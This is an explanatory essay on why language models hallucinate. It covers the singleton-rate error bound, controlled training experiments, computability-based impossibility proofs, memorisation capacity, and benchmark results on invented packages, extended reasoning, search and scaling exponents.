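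Spelling is different because it follows patterns that carry over to new words. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, expresses the difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible combination. For birthdays, this dimension grows with the number of people, since one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. For grammar, it is much smaller. Breaking a required format could also count as an error, but a format is usually a short rule that a model can learn from examples. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect format errors, and it doesn't support LeCun's separate claim that language models are uncontrollable.

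### Why minimising cross-entropy keeps δ small

Take all the texts that the model rates above the threshold. They make up some share of the model's own output and some share of the training distribution, and δ is the difference between the two. Suppose the shares are 70% and 60%, so that δ is 0.1. One could multiply the probability of all these texts by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to one. The cross-entropy would then change by

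log(1 + 0.7(s − 1)) − 0.6 log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6, which equals δ. The cross-entropy is lowest at s = 0.64, where the two shares match. As long as δ is not zero, training can still lower the cross-entropy with a simple adjustment, so any network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ.

This form of calibration compares how often texts occur in the data and in the model's output, whereas calibration usually compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Suppose people asked for a birthday give the date 90% of the time and write "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always abstains writes "I don't know" 100% of the time, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. The model never errs, and its confidence might even be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but it imitates the text poorly.

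A model that only repeats training examples word for word never errs either. It assigns zero probability to valid text it hasn't seen, so its δ equals the share of such text in the distribution, and its cross-entropy on new text is infinite. Developers who select models for low cross-entropy on new text will reject both models.

### From one-off facts to a floor on errors

Using the bound requires an estimate of how much of the distribution consists of facts absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised one, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training set contains ten mentions of birthdays, four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each of three other people's. If we remove one mention at random, the chance that the other nine don't include that person is 30%, because three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once. So about 30% of further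 mentions should be of people not in the training set. This estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Dividing by the five people instead of the ten mentions would wrongly give 60%.

For a person who does not appear in the training data, Kalai and colleagues assume that every date is equally likely. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues point out that one can then imagine the true date being drawn after training has finished, since the model's labels cannot depend on it. If the model labels 20% of the dates valid, it rejects the true date 80% of the time and accepts 20% of the false ones. Averaged over the two halves of the test, it is wrong on 50% of the items, and the same is true for any other percentage. Misclassification is therefore about half the share of unseen facts or more. The factor of 2 in the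 bound cancels the half, and the singleton rate, sr, estimates the unseen share. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid answers, since both the true date and "I don't know" are valid. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample.

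The formula is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in *Nature*, with the same constants. The 35 comes from the expression 6 ln(3N/γ) in the proof, where γ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. At γ = 1%, the part without N is 6 ln 300, or 34.2, rounded up to 35.

Kalai and colleagues also proved an upper limit by describing an algorithm that nearly reaches the floor. It memorises every date it has seen. For anyone else it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 99% probability its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the two formulas give:

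| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Floor for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the formula gives no floor because its allowance for chance is too large. Models trained on less data may still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say in their summary that a 20% singleton rate implies hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays. This leaves out the smaller terms but is nearly right for a large training set.

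Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter to the theorem because they indicate how many other facts are missing from that data. The theorem does not imply that models get the singletons wrong, since the memorising algorithm reproduces every one of them correctly. The error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, weighted by how often each question comes up in the training text, so a question about Einstein counts for more than one about somebody with a single obituary.

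The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of the answers to birthday questions in the text are "I don't know", a calibrated model gives that answer 10% of the time when asked about someone whose birthday it hasn't learned, and invents a date the other 90% of the time. The people who wrote down dates mostly knew them, but the model has learned how often people abstain without learning to abstain when it lacks the answer.

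Real facts are less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A model can use a person's first name, for example, to narrow down the year they were born, but such clues rarely identify the day.

### What lowers the floor, and what does not

The argument uses only the probability of a complete response, so it does not depend on the order in which the words are written. Kalai and colleagues state in their preprint that the analysis covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text. They consider word-by-word prediction statistically unimportant, since people speak that way too. A diffusion language model can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, but if it matched the same distribution equally well, it would have the same lower bound on its error rate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. LeCun's proposed system, which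 searches for a good answer before putting it into words, might avoid the bound, but only because it would no longer simply imitate text.

The singleton bound doesn't include the number of parameters either. A network ten times as large has the same singleton rate if it is trained on the same text.

More training data can lower the singleton rate if it repeats the same facts. Suppose each mention in a body of text is equally likely to be of any of 1,000 people. The expected singleton rate is 37% with 1,000 mentions, 0.7% with 5,000, and below 0.01% with 10,000. But if a developer adds more local newspapers, with obituaries of people nobody else writes about, the new text adds new facts that appear only once, and the rate may not fall. The floor then applies to questions drawn from the enlarged text, though the model may still do better on questions from the original text.

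In practice a few people get most of the mentions and many get one or two. If mentions fall off as 1/k² from the most famous person to the k-th, ten times as much text cuts the singleton rate by about two-thirds. If they fall off as 1/k^1.1, which leaves far more of the text to obscure people, the same increase cuts the rate by only about a fifth. The benefit of a larger training set therefore depends heavily on how obscure the questions are, and measurements of models of different sizes on rare facts are a better guide than the theorem.

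The floor applies only to calibrated base models. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it knows and otherwise say "I don't know". Their theorem implies that a base model that never erred on such facts would be badly calibrated. Post-training can move a model in that direction, because its objective is no longer only to match the text. OpenAI's published histograms for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This does not establish that the model hallucinated less, since a model can depart from the training distribution by guessing confidently as easily as by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute whether a model moves towards guessing or abstaining to how its answers are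 graded, so their *Nature* paper tests stated penalties for errors.

### When the model is a poor fit

Even a fact that appears many times in the training data can come out wrong if the model represents it badly. Kalai and colleagues cover this case with a second version of the bound. They consider every classifier that one could build from a given family of models by changing the parameters or the threshold, and write opt for the error rate of the best one. Then

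err ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ

The trigram model described earlier makes errors because of its architecture. It cannot distinguish the "her mind" sentence from the "his mind" one, so at any threshold it labels a given ending the same way in both and is right in only one. This makes opt 50%. For questions with C possible answers, one of them right and no option to abstain, the bound becomes err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt, which gives an error rate of at least 50% when there are two answers. A longer context would help the trigram model, but more text would not.

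Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter first and reliably answers 1. The difficulty came from how the network receives text, but different training and more computation at answering time fixed it without changing the order in which the model writes. Kalai and colleagues add that the question may be unusual compared with the training text, though they think this matters less.

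The same term may explain invented book and article references. These have been among the best-known hallucinations, even though publications should have a low singleton rate, since each usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, a curriculum vitae and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does. If so, a larger network could plausibly store them better and make fewer errors about references, but it might do no better on unpublished birthdays.

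### Experiments with a controlled singleton rate

It is difficult to count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data. For *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore built small training sets with known singleton rates. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact gave an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 facts. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

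This is half the singleton rate, but it does not contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the relationship but not its size. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied widely between types of model, and did not try to fit them. A bigram model is also poorly suited to such data. It predicts the year from the genre alone, without using the film, so some of its errors would occur even without any rare facts.

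They then fine-tuned four transformers, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each, such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates the models learned faster, hallucinated less and answered direct questions more accurately. But here too something else changed with the singleton rate, because the models trained at lower rates had fewer facts to memorise. Each training set had 10,000 examples, so almost every biography was different at a rate of 99.8%, whereas at most about 5,800 could be different at 15.5%.

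Their second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the singleton rate fixed and changing the miscalibration. They trained the smaller T5 normally for the first two-thirds of training, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving but hallucination stayed high. This is better evidence for the theory than the first experiment, because we wouldn't ordinarily expect a model to become more truthful as its fit to the data gets worse.

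But the result depended on the network. In both GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the beginning of training reduced it by 8–10%. Present-day assistants are more closely related to GPT-2, so the 40% figure is probably weak evidence about them. A lower bound is compatible with all of these results, since a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less but doesn't have to. All four models write from left to right, so the order of writing can't explain the difference either.

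Miao and Kearns take their results as an argument against always removing duplicates from training data. But copying an obituary gives a model no information about people who have no obituary in the data. Copying lowers the number of facts that appear exactly once, but Turing's estimate is valid only for independently drawn examples, which deliberate copies are not. Their paper is also not entirely independent of the theory. They thank Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala for discussions, and the reviewers they list have the same initials and affiliations as those two.

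### Must every program hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) made a much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They used computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot calculate, to argue that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many questions, whatever its architecture, training or size. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a slightly stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but argued that it has no practical importance.

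The proof starts by putting all possible programs in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. It then defines a set of correct answers. For the first question, any answer is correct except the one program 1 gives. For the second, any answer is correct except those of programs 1 and 2, and so on. Program 50 is therefore wrong on question 50 and every question after it, and every other program is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onward. The proof relies only on the fact that language models are programs, so it applies equally to every architecture.

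This seems to contradict Kalai and colleagues' example of a program that never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer, but the definitions differ. Kalai and colleagues always count an abstention as valid, whereas the invented answer key can exclude "I don't know". The proof also has little relevance to birthdays, because it depends on an answer key designed to defeat every program, and birthdays are not designed that way.

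Suzuki and colleagues instead object that infinitely many questions can, even taken together, be extremely rare. Suppose somebody picks the number 1 with a probability of one half, 2 with one quarter, 3 with one eighth and so on. The chance of picking a number above 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. Similarly, a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks. They prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

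Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every question in its training data along with an answer, and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, nearly every short question will have appeared, and very long questions are rare. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, whereas LeCun estimates that a large model is trained on 30 trillion words. They acknowledge that the proof requires an enormous amount of data, and say they aimed only to answer the argument from computability. They also show that no method can do much better without assuming something about language.

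Their result is consistent with the singleton bound, because the singleton rate is close to zero when the training set already contains almost every question anyone will ask. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects that proofs like Xu and colleagues' show that failures must occur but not how many to expect on a given task. The singleton bound does give a number, but only under its stylised assumptions.

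### Breadth against validity

A model can avoid false statements by saying less. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) study this trade-off formally. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the results, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (mode collapse).

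Both of the models that escaped the classification bound have a limited range of output. The one that always abstains produces a single sentence, and the one that repeats its training examples never produces anything new. The repetition in Miao and Kearns' experiment probably works in a similar way, by making the model more likely to write about facts it has seen often. They warn that a model could keep returning to the repeated examples, and compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's assistant that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single feature inside it.

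The loss of breadth matters more for some tasks than others. Someone who asks for a birthday wants the right date or an admission that the model doesn't know it, not a representative sample of plausible dates. Breadth does matter when someone asks for ten different short stories, because the model has to produce ten that differ from each other.

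## Does hallucination fall as models and their computation grow?

The simplest argument for scale is that a larger network can make fewer errors in two ways that the singleton bound allows. It can store more of the facts in its training text, and it can learn patterns that a smaller network represents badly, as the trigram model did with "her mind" and "his mind".

### How many facts a network can hold

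Information theory measures facts in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so specifying a birthday, one of 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers on data sets of increasing size and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They counted everything a model retained about its particular training examples, so their figure should be somewhat higher.

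These figures allow a rough estimate of the capacity needed for rare facts. In such experiments, one artificial biography holds about 47.6 bits, excluding the person's name, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Biographies of all 8 billion people would hold about 380 billion bits, enough to fill a network of 190 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, has 671 billion parameters, more than three times that number. The estimate leaves out names, grammar and everything else a model has to learn, but it suggests that lack of capacity isn't why the largest current models get obscure birthdays wrong.

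Storing a fact also takes repetition. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. Developers usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Thousands of pages mention a celebrity's birthday, so it still appears thousands of times in training, while a little-known person's birthday may appear only once.

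### What happens when the training data contains every answer

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tested how well models of different sizes reproduce facts known to be in their training data. The facts came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. The researchers trained transformers with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on these triplets, then gave each model the first two parts of a triplet and had it complete the third. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data. Each triplet appeared once per pass through the data, whereas ordinary text can repeat a fact in different words.

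On the same data, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. But the largest model still answered about 5% of questions wrongly, although it had been trained on every fact at least 100 times and the data set was only 1% of the full graph. Hron and colleagues calculated that reaching a rate this low requires a network about ten times as large as the usual rule for dividing computation between parameters and data recommends. Models of every size needed at least 20 passes over the data to come close to their own minimum hallucination rates.

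The remaining 5% probably did not come from a lack of capacity either. The small data set had about 6.5 million triplets, averaging only about 13 tokens each, and at 2 bits per parameter the largest model could store nearly 500 bits per triplet. When Hron and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always took the most probable token, the hallucination rate fell to about 1.5%. Roughly 70% of the errors therefore came from randomly sampling a less probable token when the most probable one was correct.

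At zero temperature, a model gives only one answer even when a question has several right ones. If it is asked 16 times for a track on an album, it names the same track every time. At higher temperatures it names more of the tracks but also invents some. This is the same trade-off between breadth and validity, in a network of fixed size.

A model of a given size hallucinated more when trained for the same number of passes on ten times as many triplets, because it had more to memorise and learning one triplet rarely helps with another. Hron and colleagues suspect that extra data helps ordinary language models because ordinary text repeats facts and contains patterns. On facts held out of training, no model's hallucination rate fell below 50%, and the rate began to rise after many passes.

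They also trained detectors to spot the hallucinations. For the most capable version, they retrained all the parameters of a copy of the model that had produced the answers to judge whether an answer was false. The larger the original model, the worse the detector scored, even though the detector was just as large. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) with recall (the share of false answers that the detector flags).

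This score depends on how often the model hallucinates, although Hron and colleagues chose it on the grounds that it does not. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones. If half of a model's answers are false, 94% of the flags are correct. If only 5% are false, 46% of the flags are correct, although the detector is just as good at telling true answers from false ones. The larger models' lower error rates may therefore explain some of the decline, and possibly all of it. The practical problem for someone using the detector is the same either way, since a larger share of the flags will be wrong for a large model.

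### Impossible tasks and invented packages

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) separates patterns from facts more clearly. It uses 270 programming requests, most of which cannot be met as stated. Some ask for something a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package (ready-made software that programmers download) that nobody has ever published. The right response is usually to point out the problem. Dasu and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model wrote the code anyway, even with a warning. They tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the responses. In a sample of 138, its verdicts matched human labels 94% of the time.

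The table gives hallucinations as a share of all requests of each kind. npm is the public collection of JavaScript packages, and Rust is a programming language.

| Parameters | Models | All 270 requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
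| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The small and large models differ in more than size. The four small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five large ones from 2025 and 2026, so the large ones also had newer training methods. Dasu and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits in every model up to 32 billion parameters and ran larger models at full precision. Size also does not predict the ranking of individual models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, hallucinated on 53% of requests and invented a use for all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages, while Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, hallucinated on 29%.

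Pairs from the same family are better evidence. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and have 21 and 117 billion parameters, and both hallucinated on 46% of requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). But although it has over five times as many parameters, it does only about 1.4 times the computation per token, because each model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger.

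Another pair in the study suggests the opposite. Dasu and colleagues ran the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, released in 2024, at 4 bits. Both versions use all their parameters for every token. The hallucination rate was 69% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. This might mean that recognising an impossible request depends more on computation per token than on storage, or that most of the gain comes before a model reaches 20 billion parameters, but two pairs are too few to tell.

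The split between the two kinds of request is easier to explain. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers repeatedly state that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. A model that has learned this principle can apply it to a request it has never seen, so the principle is a pattern in the sense of the classification theorem, and a better network can learn it better. But no principle establishes that `serde_ultra` is not a Rust package, since `serde` is a real package and "ultra" is an ordinary addition to a name.

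Almost nobody writes down that a package doesn't exist, so the model would have to infer it from never having seen the name. But models fail to store many real packages that appear only once or twice in their training data, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would reject real software too. Names with a visible flaw are much easier to reject. Across all 17 models, a misspelled version of a real package led to a hallucination 14% of the time, compared with 94% for a correctly spelled fictional npm package.

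Arbitrary facts also vary in difficulty. Among the five largest models, the rate was 87% for npm packages, 50% for Python modules and 15% for Java libraries. MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering, had a rate of 50% for npm and Rust together, so the 85% average is not a limit for models of that size.

Some of these failures reflect a lack of control rather than knowledge. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model generated a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code. Requests phrased as internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43–44% for those phrased as a learner's or a casual question, though each request appeared in only one phrasing.

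### When the pattern itself is false

Learning patterns in human text better doesn't always make a model more truthful, because some common claims in that text are false. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, because they had learned the misconceptions better. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and for a while this finding was among the best-known arguments that scale would not eliminate false answers.

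It did not hold as a general rule. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that post-training improved it greatly. Such training is well suited to correcting misconceptions, because the correct answers are also common on the internet and the model only has to favour them. The model can't do this for a birthday it never learned.

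### The newest models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests frontier models on facts without access to outside sources. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in version 1.1, covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, calculated as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. A net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining does not lower it.

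The table uses the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November 2026. The page names the three best models on each measure. Figures marked with a tilde or "at most" follow from the measures' definitions and from a model's absence from a top three.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
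| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 54 | ~59% | ~5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 48 | at most 66% | at most ~18% | at most ~55% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 46 | 68% | ~22% | ~69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | at most 46 | at most ~49% | ~2–4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to about two-thirds of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Combining the two middle columns shows that about 7% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gives are wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. A company that wanted the most correct answers would therefore choose a different model from one that wanted the smallest share of wrong answers.

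Accuracy and the hallucination rate have moved independently since the test began. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy and suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it has 3 trillion parameters. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of small models, had the lowest hallucination rate at 28%, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were both at 48%. Artificial Analysis later listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, as the lowest on the same version of the test, at 1%. A low rate doesn't require a large model or even knowledge, since a program that always abstained would score 0%.

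Accuracy and hallucination rate also change independently between successive models from one company. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, with accuracy 4 points higher than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%. Version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped the questions that had become too easy, so these older figures are not comparable with those in the table.

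None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because companies rarely publish parameter counts and also change the training data, the post-training and the amount of reasoning from one model to the next. Grok 4's size plausibly helped its accuracy, in line with the measurements of capacity. The differences in hallucination rate are much harder to attribute to size, since a model with a billion parameters can have the lowest rate and the model with the highest accuracy guesses so often. Training models to abstain is a more obvious explanation.

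### Longer reasoning

Developers can also increase the computation a model uses for each answer. This has worked very well in mathematics, because a model that writes out more steps can reach results it could not reach at once. To test whether it also helps with facts, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran 14 reasoning models without search on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They raised the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's models, including the open gpt-oss-20b, and for xAI's Grok-3 mini, and they raised the token budget for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise write "I don't know".

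For most models, longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but answered about the same share of questions correctly. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points when effort went from low to medium, but nothing further at high effort.

Wrong answers often became more common. The table shows the change on SimpleQA from the least to the most reasoning, as a share of all questions.

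| Model | Change in wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Most of these changes came from how often the models abstained rather than from what they knew. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Conversely, when Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead in 93% of cases and answered correctly in the rest. Longer reasoning therefore acts rather like a change in the threshold for answering, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

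The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how more reasoning can lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Asked when a researcher received an honour, the model abstained at low effort. At high effort it wrote "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details such as what the researcher's CV would say, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Across a sample of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Building on an early guess in this way resembles the snowballing inside long answers, but it happens before the answer begins.

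Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. If a fact is arbitrary and the model's parameters contain no information about it, no amount of computation with the same parameters can supply that information. This is correct, but it only limits what a model can get from its parameters, and a short answer may not use everything in them. For example, a model may fail to name a film's director immediately but succeed after recalling the cast and the year. The gains on FRAMES are consistent with this explanation, as is Zhao and colleagues' remark that some reasoning can be better than none, even where further reasoning adds little. The argument also doesn't rule out using the extra computation to notice that the information is missing and abstain.

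Later results mostly agree on accuracy. In the November 2026 ranking of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right at maximum effort and 67% one setting lower. Results on abstention are mixed. In Dasu and colleagues' study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not reason first. The two models are the same size but also differ in training. MiniMax-M3, however, reasoned longest of all and had the lowest rate, 23%. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor guessed nearly every time when it reasoned extensively, but Astra's rate of 51% was at maximum effort, so extensive reasoning does not always lead to such frequent guessing.

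Long deliberation can also keep a model from answering. MiniMax-M3 used its entire budget of 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of 361 requests, eight of which were solvable. With a budget eight times as large, it finished 23 of the 28 but ran out of tokens again on the other five.

### What search adds

Search gives a model outside information, which longer reasoning can't. For The New York Times, the start-up Oumi used the SimpleQA questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct when the feature ran on Gemini 2, and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3. Without search, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini got 16% and 21% right on the same questions. The gap is only a rough indication of the effect of search, because these are different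 models and Oumi did not run Gemini without search, but it is far larger than any gain Zhao and colleagues got from longer reasoning.

The remaining errors were often of the other kind, in which the answer contradicts text the model was given. For one question, Google found the page that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame and still claimed there was no record of his induction. Larger or better-trained models could plausibly misread pages less often, even where they can't reduce errors about unseen facts, because misreading doesn't come from a gap in stored knowledge.

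The answers also became harder to check. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. This works out to a fall from about 54% to 40% in the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported, even though accuracy rose. Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes, and Google called the study flawed because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

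An even simpler lookup would catch invented packages by comparing every package name in the code with the public registry. Dasu and colleagues found that in 47% of hallucinations, the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, which this kind of check could flag. Another 43% involve only real software but include a false claim in a comment or in the explanation, so a registry check would miss them.

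### Are the returns to scale too small?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scale can never make these models reliable enough for science. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's error falls as a power of the resources that go into it:

error ∝ C^(−α)

Here C might be training computation, and α is the scaling exponent. To divide the error by k, a developer must multiply C by k^(1/α), a factor that is very large when α is small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used cross-entropy as the error and measured an exponent of about 0.05 for training computation.

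| Exponent α | Increase needed to halve the error | Increase needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

If hallucination followed the first row, Coveney and Succi would be right that scientific reliability is out of reach by any reasonable measure. They suspect that the small exponents have the same source as the models' ability to learn. A network turns inputs with a bell-shaped distribution into outputs with a very different one, which they think lets errors accumulate. They add that chance correlations multiply as data sets grow. They do not think this dooms all future AI, but they want research to rely more on understanding the structure of each problem.

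However, the argument depends on the exponent for false statements, and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is for cross-entropy. Most cross-entropy comes from choices of wording that don't affect truth, and no model can reduce it to zero, because people continue the same text in different ways. The rate of false statements can therefore fall a lot while cross-entropy barely changes.

Dasu and colleagues' size groups allow a crude estimate of exponents for false statements, using parameters in place of computation. The geometric mean of parameter counts is about 33 times as high in the largest group as in the smallest. The fall from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities gives an exponent of 0.28, so twelve times as many parameters would halve the rate. The exponent is 0.10 for all nonexistent software and 0.05 for npm and Rust packages, where halving the rate would take about 3 million times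 as many parameters. The larger models are also newer, so these exponents probably include some improvement that came from better training.

On this evidence, Coveney and Succi are roughly right about arbitrary facts that a model has to recall without outside help, but too pessimistic about patterns. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, likewise derives exponents that depend on the mixture of tasks, especially how much structure the tasks share. It also argues that every task has a maximum reliability, whatever the model's scale.

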